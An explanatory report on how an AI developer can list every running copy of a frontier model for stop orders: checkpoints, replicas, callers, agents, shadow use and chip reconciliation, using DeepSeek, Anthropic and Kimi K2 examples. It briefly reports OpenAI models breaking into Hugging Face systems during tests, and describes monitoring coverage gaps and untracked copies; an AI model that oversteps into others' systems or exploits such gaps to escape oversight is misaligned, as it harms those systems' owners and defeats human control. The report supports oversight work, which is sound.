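# Listing Every Running Copy of a Frontier Model Inside an AI Developer

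## What a complete list of running copies would contain

A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its day, runs those models for its own work as well as for customers. Its programmers write code with them, its training systems use them to produce and grade material for the next model, its test teams evaluate them, and contractors access them from outside. An inventory of running copies is a complete list, for a stated moment, of all these uses and the machines running the copies. Staff mainly need one when someone orders a trained model stopped inside the company and they must say where it runs.

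A government can give the order. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The controls lasted from 12 June to 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, a developer that cannot tell which users an order covers can comply only by suspending access for everyone.

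A developer can also give the order itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, the company's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security tests. OpenAI then paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, and staff went through the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. To apply such a pause, staff must know which model each run uses and which tools it has.

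Withdrawing a product would not stop the copies that a company runs for its own use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release; Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders know very little about what happens in that period, so Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call their account of how internal systems differ from public ones speculative.

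### From a file to a running model

Training a model produces its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is a saved file of those weights at one stage of training. It runs only after software copies the weights into the memory of a group of accelerators, chips such as GPUs or TPUs built for the arithmetic that models need. A replica is one copy of the weights, loaded on its group of chips and ready to answer requests. Programs send requests to an endpoint, a network address served by one or more replicas.

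Several kinds of caller use an endpoint. A person may send it messages by typing into a chat window. A batch job sends many requests from a queue without a person waiting, for example to produce training data. Test teams run evaluations through a harness, which is software that gives a model tasks and tools and records what it does. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. An agent may also start sub-agents to do parts of its task.

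A screen that shows much of this already exists for small installations. *AIvailable* (2025), a design for serving language models on mixed and older GPUs, includes an interface that lists each model's running instances, the GPUs that host them and the network port for each. It uses "instance" to mean a replica of a model, but others use the word for a conversation, an agent or a whole deployment, which gives very different counts.

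Suppose a developer loads one checkpoint as 40 replicas of eight accelerators each, and each replica works on up to 50 requests at a time. Three hundred staff each have two coding sessions open, and every session has started four sub-agents. An engineer asked for the number of instances could truthfully answer 1 (the checkpoint), 40 (replicas), 320 (chips), as many as 2,000 (requests in progress), 600 (sessions) or 3,000 (agents, counting sub-agents). Two open sessions per person is plausible, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. At any moment, many of the 3,000 agents are waiting for a test to finish or a person to reply, and no accelerator is working for them.

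A conversation also isn't tied to a particular replica. The calling program usually stores the text so far and resends it with every turn, while a replica holds at most a temporary cache of it. Two successive turns can go to replicas in different buildings. An agent may also use one model for planning and a cheaper one for routine steps, so it can depend on replicas of more than one checkpoint. An order to "stop that instance" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies whether it means a replica, a conversation, or an agent.

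### The path of one request

A staff member might ask a coding tool to fix a failing test. The tool, running on a laptop or a remote development machine, combines the instruction, code excerpts and the conversation so far. It can save a transcript of the session under the person's name. If it saves the transcript only on that machine, a search of the company's central records will not find it.

The tool sends the text to an endpoint along with a credential, typically a secret key or a short-lived token. A gateway checks the credential and can log it along with the time, the size of the request and the model name. If the credential belongs to a team or an automated service, it doesn't identify the person. The model name may be an alias such as "latest", which can point to a different checkpoint a few days later. A routing program then resolves the alias to a checkpoint and picks a replica.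 Unless it records the checkpoint, nobody can later be certain which one it chose.

At the replica, serving software groups the request with others, and the accelerators generate the answer piece by piece. The possible records at this stage are the replica's identifier, its checkpoint, and the amount of text it read and wrote. Whether or not anybody is logging conversations, the scheduler, which is the software that assigns jobs to machines, also records which job holds which chips. Staff can use the scheduler's records to learn, for example, that a job under a certain account has occupied eight accelerators since Tuesday, but not what anyone asked the model.

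The answer goes back to the tool and may well include an instruction to open a file or rerun the test. The tool carries out the action, can log it, and sends the result to the endpoint as a new request. One typed sentence can set off dozens of these rounds. If the tool starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent also sends requests to the endpoint, perhaps under the same credential, and the only evidence of what started it is any note the parent made.

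A well-equipped developer would record the person's name, the credential, the checkpoint and the set of chips in four separate places. An identifier attached to the request at every step would link these records. Without one, staff have to match entries by time, which is workable for a single endpoint with little traffic but not for a busy one.

### The four lists

A developer has to decide what belongs on its lists before drawing them up, and the definitions in the literature on internal use were written for other purposes. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, which leaves out the released model that staff use every day. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop the exclusivity requirement for this reason. They count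 any model that does privileged tasks inside the lab: AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluations, safety work, and the upkeep of core infrastructure. Their definition seems better for disclosure, but it is still too narrow for a stop order, since a copy that drafts emails for the sales team, or that nobody is using, can hold the same weights as the one that writes training code. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that risk reports can generally concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model, which is sensible for those reports but doesn't help a developer find its other models.

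An inventory of running copies needs separate lists of checkpoints, replicas, callers and agents, because each of these can outlast the others.

**Stored checkpoints and derivatives.** This list gives every saved file of weights, where it is stored, and which model it was made from (its parent). A model family has many such files, including checkpoints from successive stages of training and variants such as the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues note that developers use helpful-only models in research. Staff also make derivative models from existing ones by further training, compression, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Further training changes the weights, so a search for identical files will miss the resulting model, and a distilled model need not share any weights with its source. Only a record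 of how staff made each model connects it to its parent.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for part of this list, a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store the parameters of an unreleased model, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. Such a registry shows where files are stored but not whether anyone has loaded them. Locking or deleting a checkpoint prevents new replicas from starting, but it does not stop a replica that already has the weights in memory. Staff also can't lock or delete a file that is missing from the list. In July 2026, OpenAI found one low-traffic checkpoint six days after staff had reported the rest of its family shut down.

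**Replicas.** Each entry links a loaded copy to its checkpoint, its accelerators, the job that started it, and its endpoint if it has one. Shutting down a replica frees its accelerators and interrupts the requests in progress. But engineers commonly design serving software to replace failed replicas, and the software cannot distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a failure. A replica that staff shut down by hand may be back in minutes unless they also withdraw the standing instruction to keep it running. Locking the central checkpoint first helps, but machines often keep a local copy of the weights for quick restarts, so the list of checkpoints should include those copies too. Callers also keep their credentials after a shutdown and will try the next replica.

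**Callers and their credentials.** Revoking a credential shuts one person or program out of an endpoint and leaves the model running for everybody else. If forty people share the credential, revoking it shuts out all forty and does not show which of them mattered. A larger gap is that a training run or batch job can load a checkpoint directly onto its own accelerators and call it there without using a shared endpoint, so there may be no endpoint credential to revoke. A developer that counted only the callers in its gateway log would miss these jobs.

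**Agents and whatever they started.** The agent program usually runs on an ordinary computer, away from the accelerators. Stopping it ends its cycle of calls and actions, but its sub-agents and any jobs it queued may keep running, and the files it changed stay changed. Shutting down the replica instead leaves the agent program running, and it may wait, retry, or switch to a substitute model if its makers provided one. The list is harder to keep when agents run for a long time. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and an agent at the long end of that range can still be running after its user has stopped work for the day. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that internal systems will have computing resources to run experiments. An agent with that permission could start a job that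 loads another replica, and the agent's entry in the list would be incomplete without that job.

The policy dispute over "kill switches" is partly about which of these lists a developer should be able to act on. In July 2026, US House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let officials order firms to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* reports that Anthropic, in a letter of 15 October to the governor, opposed any requirement for switches that shut down entire models. Anthropic preferred disabling a problematic agent or cutting off a particular customer, which it argued would be more effective. Shutting down a whole model requires complete lists of checkpoints and replicas. Anthropic's alternative requires accurate lists of callers and agents instead. It is less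 disruptive, but those lists change by the minute and are probably no easier to keep.

Totals can't replace any of the lists. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose, among other things, the share of internal inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that goes to internally deployed models, measured in GPU-hours, tokens or arithmetic operations. A developer could report that share precisely and still be unable to identify the machines running those models.

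### Listing, logging and reviewing

A company lists a use when it knows that the use exists, including which team runs which checkpoint in which harness. It logs the use when it keeps a record of the inputs and outputs. It reviews the use when a person or program examines the log, or the traffic as it passes, and can respond. Companies can do any of these without the others. For example, a company may list a test team's harness but discard its transcripts, or log all traffic through a shared endpoint under a credential that nobody can trace to a user.

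The survey behind Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) offered AI companies separate answers for keeping full logs of staff inputs and model outputs for at least 30 days, analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that edits or resamples suspicious outputs. A company could also answer that it did not yet keep logs but had a written plan to start once its models reached a certain capability. Charnock and colleagues also list interaction logging and output monitoring as separate safeguards.

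OpenAI's August 2026 account shows that a developer can know about runs without reviewing them. Before the July incident, the company focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It did not monitor all the inference and training runs that used tools. A developer might leave such a gap partly because monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its newer system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Detectors run on every piece of text a model generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the system. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish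 within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one called Sol, and for all tool-using inference of a stronger model, Astra. Applying that requirement to every run depends on somebody having a list of the runs. Without one, a monitoring team that examines everything it receives will report full coverage even if it receives only nine in ten runs.

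After an order arrives, staff can list the current replicas by querying the machines, but they cannot recover last week's list that way. A recital in the EU code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, says that information relevant to a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident. It concludes that developers must keep track of this information beforehand.

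### Shadow use

Shadow use is any use of a model that is missing, deliberately or by oversight, from the records meant to cover it. The tool-using runs that OpenAI left unmonitored before July did not become shadow use by going unmonitored, because the monitoring was never meant to cover them. If the company had required every run to appear in a register, any run missing from it would have been shadow use, even if it was harmless.

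Some shadow use is deliberate. Stix and colleagues mention intruders who run hidden jobs on a developer's machines, and an employee might also keep a private project unrecorded. Shadow use can also easily arise without bad intent. For example, a researcher might load an old checkpoint for an afternoon's comparison and forget to shut it down, or a team might distil a small model for sorting documents and never register it as a derivative. An engineer might change the default model in a shared tool, so that several hundred colleagues start using a checkpoint they didn't ask for.

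That last case also arises outside the industry. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including third-party products built with its technology. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security firm BreachLock, pointed out in Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026) that an employee might send data to DeepSeek through such a product without knowing which model handled the request. He sells security services, and his remark concerns ordinary offices. But a developer's staff also work through tools that choose a model for them, so asking them which models they use will not complete a list of callers. Replicas can at least be checked another way, since a loaded copy takes up accelerator memory whether or not anyone remembers starting it.

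## DeepSeek's serving system: how a running copy ties up identifiable chips

The weights of a frontier model are too large for one chip, so each copy occupies a group of chips for as long as it stays loaded. A developer can therefore look for unlisted copies by starting with all the chips it owns or rents, ruling out those whose use somebody can explain, and inspecting the rest. How well this works depends on how many chips a copy needs and whether it shares them with anything else. DeepSeek has published figures relevant to both.

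### How much memory one copy needs

Developers of closed models don't publish how large those models are. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of three faults in its serving systems, reports only that the company divides each Claude model among "tens of chips or more". The arithmetic here therefore uses an open model, Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French developer Mistral released in October 2026. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to Mistral (2026). At 8 bits (one byte) each, they fill about 1,050 GB. Holding them takes at least 14 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, or 6 with 192 GB.

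Only 52 billion of those parameters are active at any one step, because Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a set of separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that 4 of 128 experts are used for each token, plus one that is always in use. This design reduces arithmetic but not memory. The next token may need a different four experts, so all 128 have to be loaded.

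A replica also needs memory for its conversations, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a performance analysis of a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2, puts this at 70 KB per token. Sixty-four conversations of 8,192 tokens each would then take up about 37 GB, and a single conversation of a million tokens about 70 GB. Fourteen 80 GB chips, the minimum for Mistral Large 4, have 70 GB left once they hold the model. It accepts up to a million tokens, so at DeepSeek's rate one full-length conversation would fill the remaining memory. Nobody would therefore choose to run it on the minimum number of chips. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight of the larger chips.

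The memory a model needs depends as much on the number of bits per parameter as on the number of parameters. DeepSeek's largest current model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), 50% more than Mistral Large 4. But DeepSeek stores different parts of the model at different precisions, so its checkpoint is only about 960 GB, or under 5 bits per parameter on average. That size comes from *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a set of instructions from the makers of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The checkpoint is too big for the four accelerators on one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, so the instructions use two trays or eight H200 chips. Even on the H200s, they limit conversations to 800,000 tokens to leave enough working memory.

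### Dividing a copy among accelerators

Engineers have three main ways to divide the weights, and they often combine them. Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of numbers inside each layer, so every chip computes part of each layer's result. The chips must combine these parts before the next layer can start. This happens many times for each token, so it is practical only over very fast links. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers, and results pass from one chip to the next. The chips communicate less this way, but each is sometimes idle.

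Expert parallelism is specific to mixture-of-experts models. Each chip holds a subset of whole experts, and the router sends every token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, according to instructions for DeepSeek V4 from Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. A token therefore moves from machine to machine and back at layer after layer.

Serving a request also has two stages that strain the hardware differently. During prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process all its tokens at once, so the limit is usually how much arithmetic the chips can do. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch weights and working memory again for every token. *Think Before You Grid-Search* modelled both stages on Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced arithmetic capacity, and found that prefill was limited by arithmetic, while decoding 64 conversations at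 once was limited by memory traffic.

Operators of large systems often give the two stages separate groups of chips for this reason. Each group loads its own copy of the weights, and the prefill group passes the conversation's working memory to the decoding group. Each answer depends on two replicas, neither of which normally serves a request from start to finish. An inventory needs to list both replicas and record that they belong together. Otherwise, staff could shut down the decoding group, see the answers stop, and leave a complete set of weights loaded in the prefill group.

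### DeepSeek's deployment units

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes this arrangement. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek ran it on Nvidia H800 chips, eight to a server (node). The smallest unit for prefill was 4 nodes, or 32 chips. DeepSeek limited tensor parallelism to groups of four chips to reduce communication, and used expert parallelism for the rest. It also loaded a second copy of 32 experts in each unit so that popular experts would not become bottlenecks.

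*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a study of a rival system, describes how DeepSeek served V3 and its reasoning model R1 some months later. The prefill unit still had 32 chips, each with one shared expert and nine routed experts. That makes 288 routed experts in total, which matches the model's 256 plus the 32 duplicates. For decoding, DeepSeek used units of 18 nodes, or 144 chips, with the experts spread across the whole unit and each chip handling its own share of the conversations. Each chip produced an average of 1,850 tokens per second.

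An H800 has 80 GB of memory, so nine of them would hold V3's weights at 8 bits. DeepSeek used 32 for prefill and 144 for decoding because larger units are more efficient. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) observes that output per node rises as more nodes share the experts. The size of a unit is an engineering choice. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the team behind SGLang, another open-source serving program, reproduced DeepSeek's system on 12 nodes of eight H100s. Those 96 chips handled both prefill and decoding, while one DeepSeek prefill unit and one decoding unit use 176 in total.

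Wide units make a running copy easier to find. Most experts exist only once in a unit, so its machines depend on one another, and staff who find one machine can follow its connections to the others. A forgotten copy on 144 chips is also hard to overlook. But a forgotten copy may run less efficiently on fewer chips, because a researcher who wants a few answers from an old checkpoint has no reason to use more chips than are needed to hold it.

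According to DeepSeek's overview of the same system, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, V3 and R1 together occupied a peak of 278 nodes (2,224 chips) and an average of 226.75 (1,814 chips) in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. At night, when fewer people used the service, DeepSeek moved nodes from it to research and training.

You can't tell from the total how many copies were running or which model each one was. If complete units of 4 and 18 nodes filled all 278 nodes at the peak, and V3 and R1 each had at least one unit of each size, there could have been as few as 17 units or as many as 59, depending on how many nodes were doing prefill. V3 and R1 share an architecture, so a unit of either takes up the same number of chips and the same amount of memory. To tell them apart, somebody has to look up which checkpoint the job loaded.

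*DeepSeek-V4* says that V4's serving software largely carries over from V3, apart from the handling of working memory. Public instructions for running V4 cover setups from eight chips, the smallest Nvidia setups for vLLM, to more than 100, in vLLM setups with separate prefill and decoding that NVIDIA describes. A given number of chips therefore corresponds to a range of possible replica counts.

### What ties a replica to its chips

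The scheduler's record is the most direct evidence, because a job normally has exclusive use of its chips until it ends. However, the record omits copies started outside the scheduler. Someone with direct access to a machine can start a copy by hand, and a research group may have a few servers that no scheduler manages.

Staff can also query an accelerator's driver, which can list the programs that hold memory on the chip and how much each one holds. If 75 of a chip's 80 GB are in use, the chip is plainly committed to some job, even if it hasn't received a request for a week. Large training runs fill memory too, so a full chip is a reason to look further but doesn't by itself prove that a model is answering requests.

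The network shows which chips belong together. In DeepSeek's clusters, a token bound for an expert on another node first crosses InfiniBand, the fast network between servers, and then NVLink, the faster connection among the chips within one. *DeepSeek-V4* includes a formula for how fast such links need to be. Communication costs no extra time if

C / B ≤ 2d,

where C is the chip's arithmetic speed, B is the bandwidth of its link, and d is a dimension of the model's experts, 3,072 for V4-Pro. The right-hand side comes to 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that sustained 1,000 trillion operations per second would need a link of about 163 GB per second to avoid waiting. An ordinary office network carries around a thousandth of that. The machines of one efficient replica therefore sit close together on special cabling, and traffic counters on the switches will show them exchanging data with one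 another at a steady, high rate. Slower links don't prevent a copy from running, but they do make it slow.

Power readings are a useful check because they don't depend on the scheduler or on staff records. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, its software uses arithmetic, memory and network so heavily at the same time that the chips' power limits hold back performance. A busy serving unit should therefore be easy to see in power readings, but an idle replica may not be, since a chip can hold weights in memory while doing almost no work. Stray servers are also easier to detect on a rack's meter than on a whole site's. If a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts, four stray servers add 40 kilowatts, which is obvious on a single rack's meter but too small to notice within the normal variation of a 15-megawatt site.

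For rented chips there is a bill. DeepSeek's overview included a calculation of this kind, which DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the average of 226.75 nodes comes to $87,072 a day:

226.75 nodes × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072.

The same calculation works in reverse. At that price, an invoice for $87,072 means 43,536 chip-hours, which could be an average of 1,814 chips over the day or 2,224 chips for a little under 20 hours. A bill shows which account paid for the chips and for how long, but not what ran on them. If a developer reserves chips for a year at a fixed price, the bill may not even show whether they were in use.

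Most of these traces vanish or go stale when a copy stops. However, when DeepSeek serves V4, it writes part of the working memory to disk so that a later request with the same opening can reuse it. Unless something deletes those files, they can outlast the copy that wrote them and show that it existed.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a developer controls 12,000 accelerators, 7,200 owned and 4,800 rented, in servers of eight. Staff take a snapshot of the scheduler's records and compare it with the register of approved jobs.

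| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Owned | 7,200 |
| Rented | 4,800 |
| **Total to explain** | **12,000** |
| Serving customers | 5,120 |
| Training runs | 4,096 |
| Batch jobs and evaluations | 1,280 |
| Endpoints for staff | 640 |
| Spare or under repair | 544 |
| **Explained** | **11,680** |
| **Remainder to inspect** | **320** |

That leaves 40 servers. If the model needs at least eight chips, they could hold up to 40 replicas. If they are grouped into systems as large as DeepSeek's larger ones, they might hold only two or three. Staff go through the servers and find three explanations. Twenty-four are running six replicas of 32 chips each, in a job that an engineer started before changing teams. Twelve are machines that the developer gave back to a cloud provider, which still bills for them. The last four have no job in the scheduler, but their memory is full because someone logged in and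 loaded a model directly.

This search is best at finding shadow use like the first group, which is large and appears in the scheduler's records under a real name. Staff found the four servers in the last group only because they started from the hardware. Checking each of the scheduler's jobs against the register would not have led them to those servers.

Staff also have to match individual machines to individual jobs, using serial numbers or some other fixed identifier, so that no chip is counted under two jobs or under a finished one. Subtracting totals alone can miss unexplained servers. Suppose the register still listed a 320-chip training run that ended on Monday. The explained jobs would then add up to 12,000 chips and the remainder would be zero, even though all 40 servers were still unaccounted for.

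They also need the starting total to be right. Finance departments' equipment purchase lists and invoices for rented machines are a good basis for it because they are independent of the engineers' records. However, these documents leave out chips that the developer uses without paying for them directly, such as a partner's cluster, trial credits from a cloud company, or the servers of a contractor who has a copy of the weights.

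Even a perfect match between chips and registered jobs will miss chips that are doing something other than what their job's entry says. An entry for a training run of 4,096 chips accounts for all 4,096, although some may hold replicas that generate answers for the model in training to learn from. An engineer could also run a private comparison on some of the chips assigned to a registered evaluation. To find these copies, staff need to know what each job has loaded. The number of unmatched chips is therefore best understood as a lower limit on what the register has missed.

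### Copies that a chip count can miss

The arithmetic sets a reassuring minimum on the hardware needed for a full-sized model, but compression lowers that minimum. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that, with most parameters at 4 bits, the model takes up about 610 GB and runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Files from Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, take up 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits and 233 GB at 1 bit. Two 192 GB accelerators could hold the smallest version, as could a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory, which would not appear on a list of accelerators.

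Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses at 1 or 2 bits, so the smallest file should not be treated as equal to the original. Running at 4 bits is a more ordinary compromise. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, for the previous generation, recommends eight H200s for the 8-bit version and four B200s for the 4-bit one. It recommends the 8-bit version for long conversations, because the 4-bit one slows down on them. A copy that does useful work can therefore realistically run on half as many chips, and a team that ignores unexplained groups of fewer than eight chips will miss it.

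Smaller relatives of a model need even fewer chips. V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released alongside V4-Pro, has 284 billion parameters. Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* describes launching it on four B200s, and Spheron describes launching it on as few as two H200s. A distilled model may be even smaller. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* describes models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as suitable for a single accelerator. Almost any engineer's development machine could run one, so the chip count is little help in finding copies at a company with thousands of such machines. For these models, staff have to rely on the records of how each was made.

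Fine-tuned variants cause the opposite problem, in which one set of chips runs several models. When engineers adapt a model to a task, they often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. Serving software can keep one copy of the base model in memory along with dozens of adapters and apply a different one to each request. If the base takes up 671 GB and each of 20 adapters takes up 1 GB, the total is 691 GB. All of it would run as one job in the scheduler, but an inventory of checkpoints would have 21 entries for it. If an order covers only one of the variants, staff can unload that adapter and leave the other 19 in service, but only if they know it is there.

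If a replica is unlabelled, staff may be able to see that a model is loaded without knowing which one. DeepSeek's recent work on V4 suggests a way to check. The company wrote V4's software so that a token's output is identical to the last bit regardless of which other requests the chips are handling. DeepSeek did this to make training reproducible and faults easier to trace, but it would also help staff identify an unknown replica. They could send the replica a fixed prompt, with random sampling switched off, and compare the result with the output of each checkpoint on their list. An exact match would be strong evidence that the replica is running that checkpoint, but a mismatch would be weaker evidence against it, since a different chip or a different compression can also change the last digits.

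Chips also switch between serving and other work during the day. DeepSeek's serving system used 51 more nodes at its peak than on average, a difference of more than 400 chips. A search in the afternoon would find those nodes serving customers, while one before dawn might find them in a training run. Both results would be correct, but combining half of one with half of the other would count some machines twice and miss others. This is why the example above begins by freezing the records at a stated time. Such counts can still miss a short job that runs between them. Eight chips running for three hours use 24 chip-hours, one twelve-thousandth of what 12,000 chips provide in a day, which is too little to show up in a monthly comparison of totals. Finding these jobs requires a continuous record of when jobs start and stop.

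Finally, monitoring a replica's chips doesn't reveal who is using it. One of DeepSeek's decoding units has 144 chips that each produce 1,850 tokens per second, for a total of about 266,000. If each agent receives 50 tokens per second while the model is writing to it, the unit can write to more than 5,000 agents at once. The same output could also go to one enormous batch job, and the power draw and memory use would look much the same.

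### Several clouds and several kinds of chip

DeepSeek's figures describe one kind of chip. Other developers have to work out the number of chips per copy for each kind they use, because it varies. V4-Pro fits on eight of Nvidia's H200s, but according to a second guide, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a compressed version needs 16 of Huawei's 128 GB accelerators or 32 of its 64 GB ones. The 320 unexplained chips in the example could hold 40 copies if they were H200s, but only 10 if they were the 64 GB Huawei accelerators.

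Anthropic's serving setup in 2025 was more complicated than DeepSeek's. It served Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers reached the models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Anthropic's own service. To list every running copy, a developer in that position must combine several sets of machine identifiers, job records and invoices, and it depends on other companies for some of them.

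Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 shows how requests can go to the wrong servers in a system of this kind, although it was written to explain three faults that affected the quality of Claude's answers, not to count replicas. The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that allowed longer conversations. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company balanced traffic sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.

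The problem affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. On Bedrock the share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18 per cent. On Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent, so a test there alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

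The fault shows why an inventory can't reliably infer from the settings which replica served a caller. Anthropic intended its routing rules to send short conversations to the ordinary servers, but some went elsewhere. Anthropic evidently had a record of which servers had answered, or could reconstruct one, since it later published the misrouted share for each platform to several decimal places.

The other two faults arose on TPUs in late August. One came from a wrong setting and made the models insert stray characters, such as Thai letters in the middle of an English answer. The other was a hidden error in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. A change to Anthropic's code had exposed it. Engineers knew where the software was installed, but they still had to work out which models the compiler error affected, one at a time. They saw it in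 Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. User reports then led them to Opus 3, where they reversed it on 12 September. They could not reproduce the error in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

Users began to complain in early August, Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, and it deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The company gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline that users noticed, the symptoms differed between platforms, and nobody connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to the load balancing. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Differences between platforms would slow a search for running copies in much the same way, but the privacy rules would not, because the search needs the identifiers of machines and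 checkpoints rather than the text of conversations.

The correction also took time to reach every platform. It was complete on Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September, two weeks after the first deployment. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, a day before the date given for Bedrock. Shutting a model down is simpler than correcting it and would probably be faster, but staff would still have to confirm the shutdown on each platform separately before calling it complete.

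## Kimi K2's training system: copies inside training runs and batch jobs

Every reinforcement-learning run contains working replicas, because a running model has to generate the attempts that the run rewards. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For much of the run, the job's chips may therefore be doing the same work as a serving cluster. But only the job itself calls these replicas, so they need not appear in any list of endpoints.

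The Chinese developer Moonshot AI described its training system in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Moonshot trained the model on Nvidia H800s.

### One round of training

Moonshot runs two programs on the same machines. The training engine adjusts the weights and the inference engine runs the model. The engines take turns using the accelerators, and each clears its data from the accelerators' memory when it is idle.

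A round begins when a central controller calls the inference engine, which writes several answers to each problem. During this phase, the training engine's copy of the weights sits in the servers' ordinary memory. Someone who queried the accelerators at this point would find a model answering requests, but later in the round they would find a training program on the same accelerators under the same job number.

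For programming tasks, Moonshot also built a system that can keep more than 10,000 sandboxes open at once. Sandboxes are isolated environments where a model's code can run without affecting other machines. Moonshot runs the most demanding environments as separate services, so part of the training run takes place outside the machines that hold the weights.

The system then scores K2's answers. If a task has a checkable answer, a program checks it, for example by running software tests. For creative writing and other matters of taste, K2 compares pairs of its own answers using written criteria. Moonshot calls the model in this role the critic and keeps training it during the run. Moonshot also trained a separate judge model to find factual claims that lack supporting evidence. Some replicas in the run may therefore only grade answers, and they may hold a different model from the one in the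 job's title. If an order covered the judge model, staff would need to know that K2's training run depended on it.

The training engine then uses the scores. For a problem x, it takes each answer y and tries to make this quantity small:

[ r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ log( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) ]²

Here r is the answer's score and r̄ is the average score of all answers to that problem. π_old(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the version of the model that generated it, and π_new(y|x) is its probability under the version being trained. The constant τ limits how far the new version moves from the old one. If an answer scores above the average, the expression shrinks as the new version makes that answer more likely.

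The formula needs a number from the old version, so engineers have a reason to keep some record of each attempt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes such a record in another training system. The serving software returns every token with its probability, and the system passes both to the trainer unchanged. The system also keeps a readable transcript for inspection but destroys the sandbox when the attempt ends, so staff could later read what the model wrote but not examine the machine it acted on.

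### Reloading a trillion parameters

The round ends when the inference engine receives the new weights. Moonshot decided against sending them through a shared file system, which would have needed several petabytes per second of bandwidth to keep delays low, and wrote a program called the checkpoint engine instead. Each of its workers copies parameters from the training engine, the workers broadcast the full set to one another, and every inference engine takes the portion it needs. A full update of K2 takes less than 30 seconds. Moonshot has published the software, and the February 2026 version, *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026), lists an update time of about 20 seconds across thousands of GPUs.

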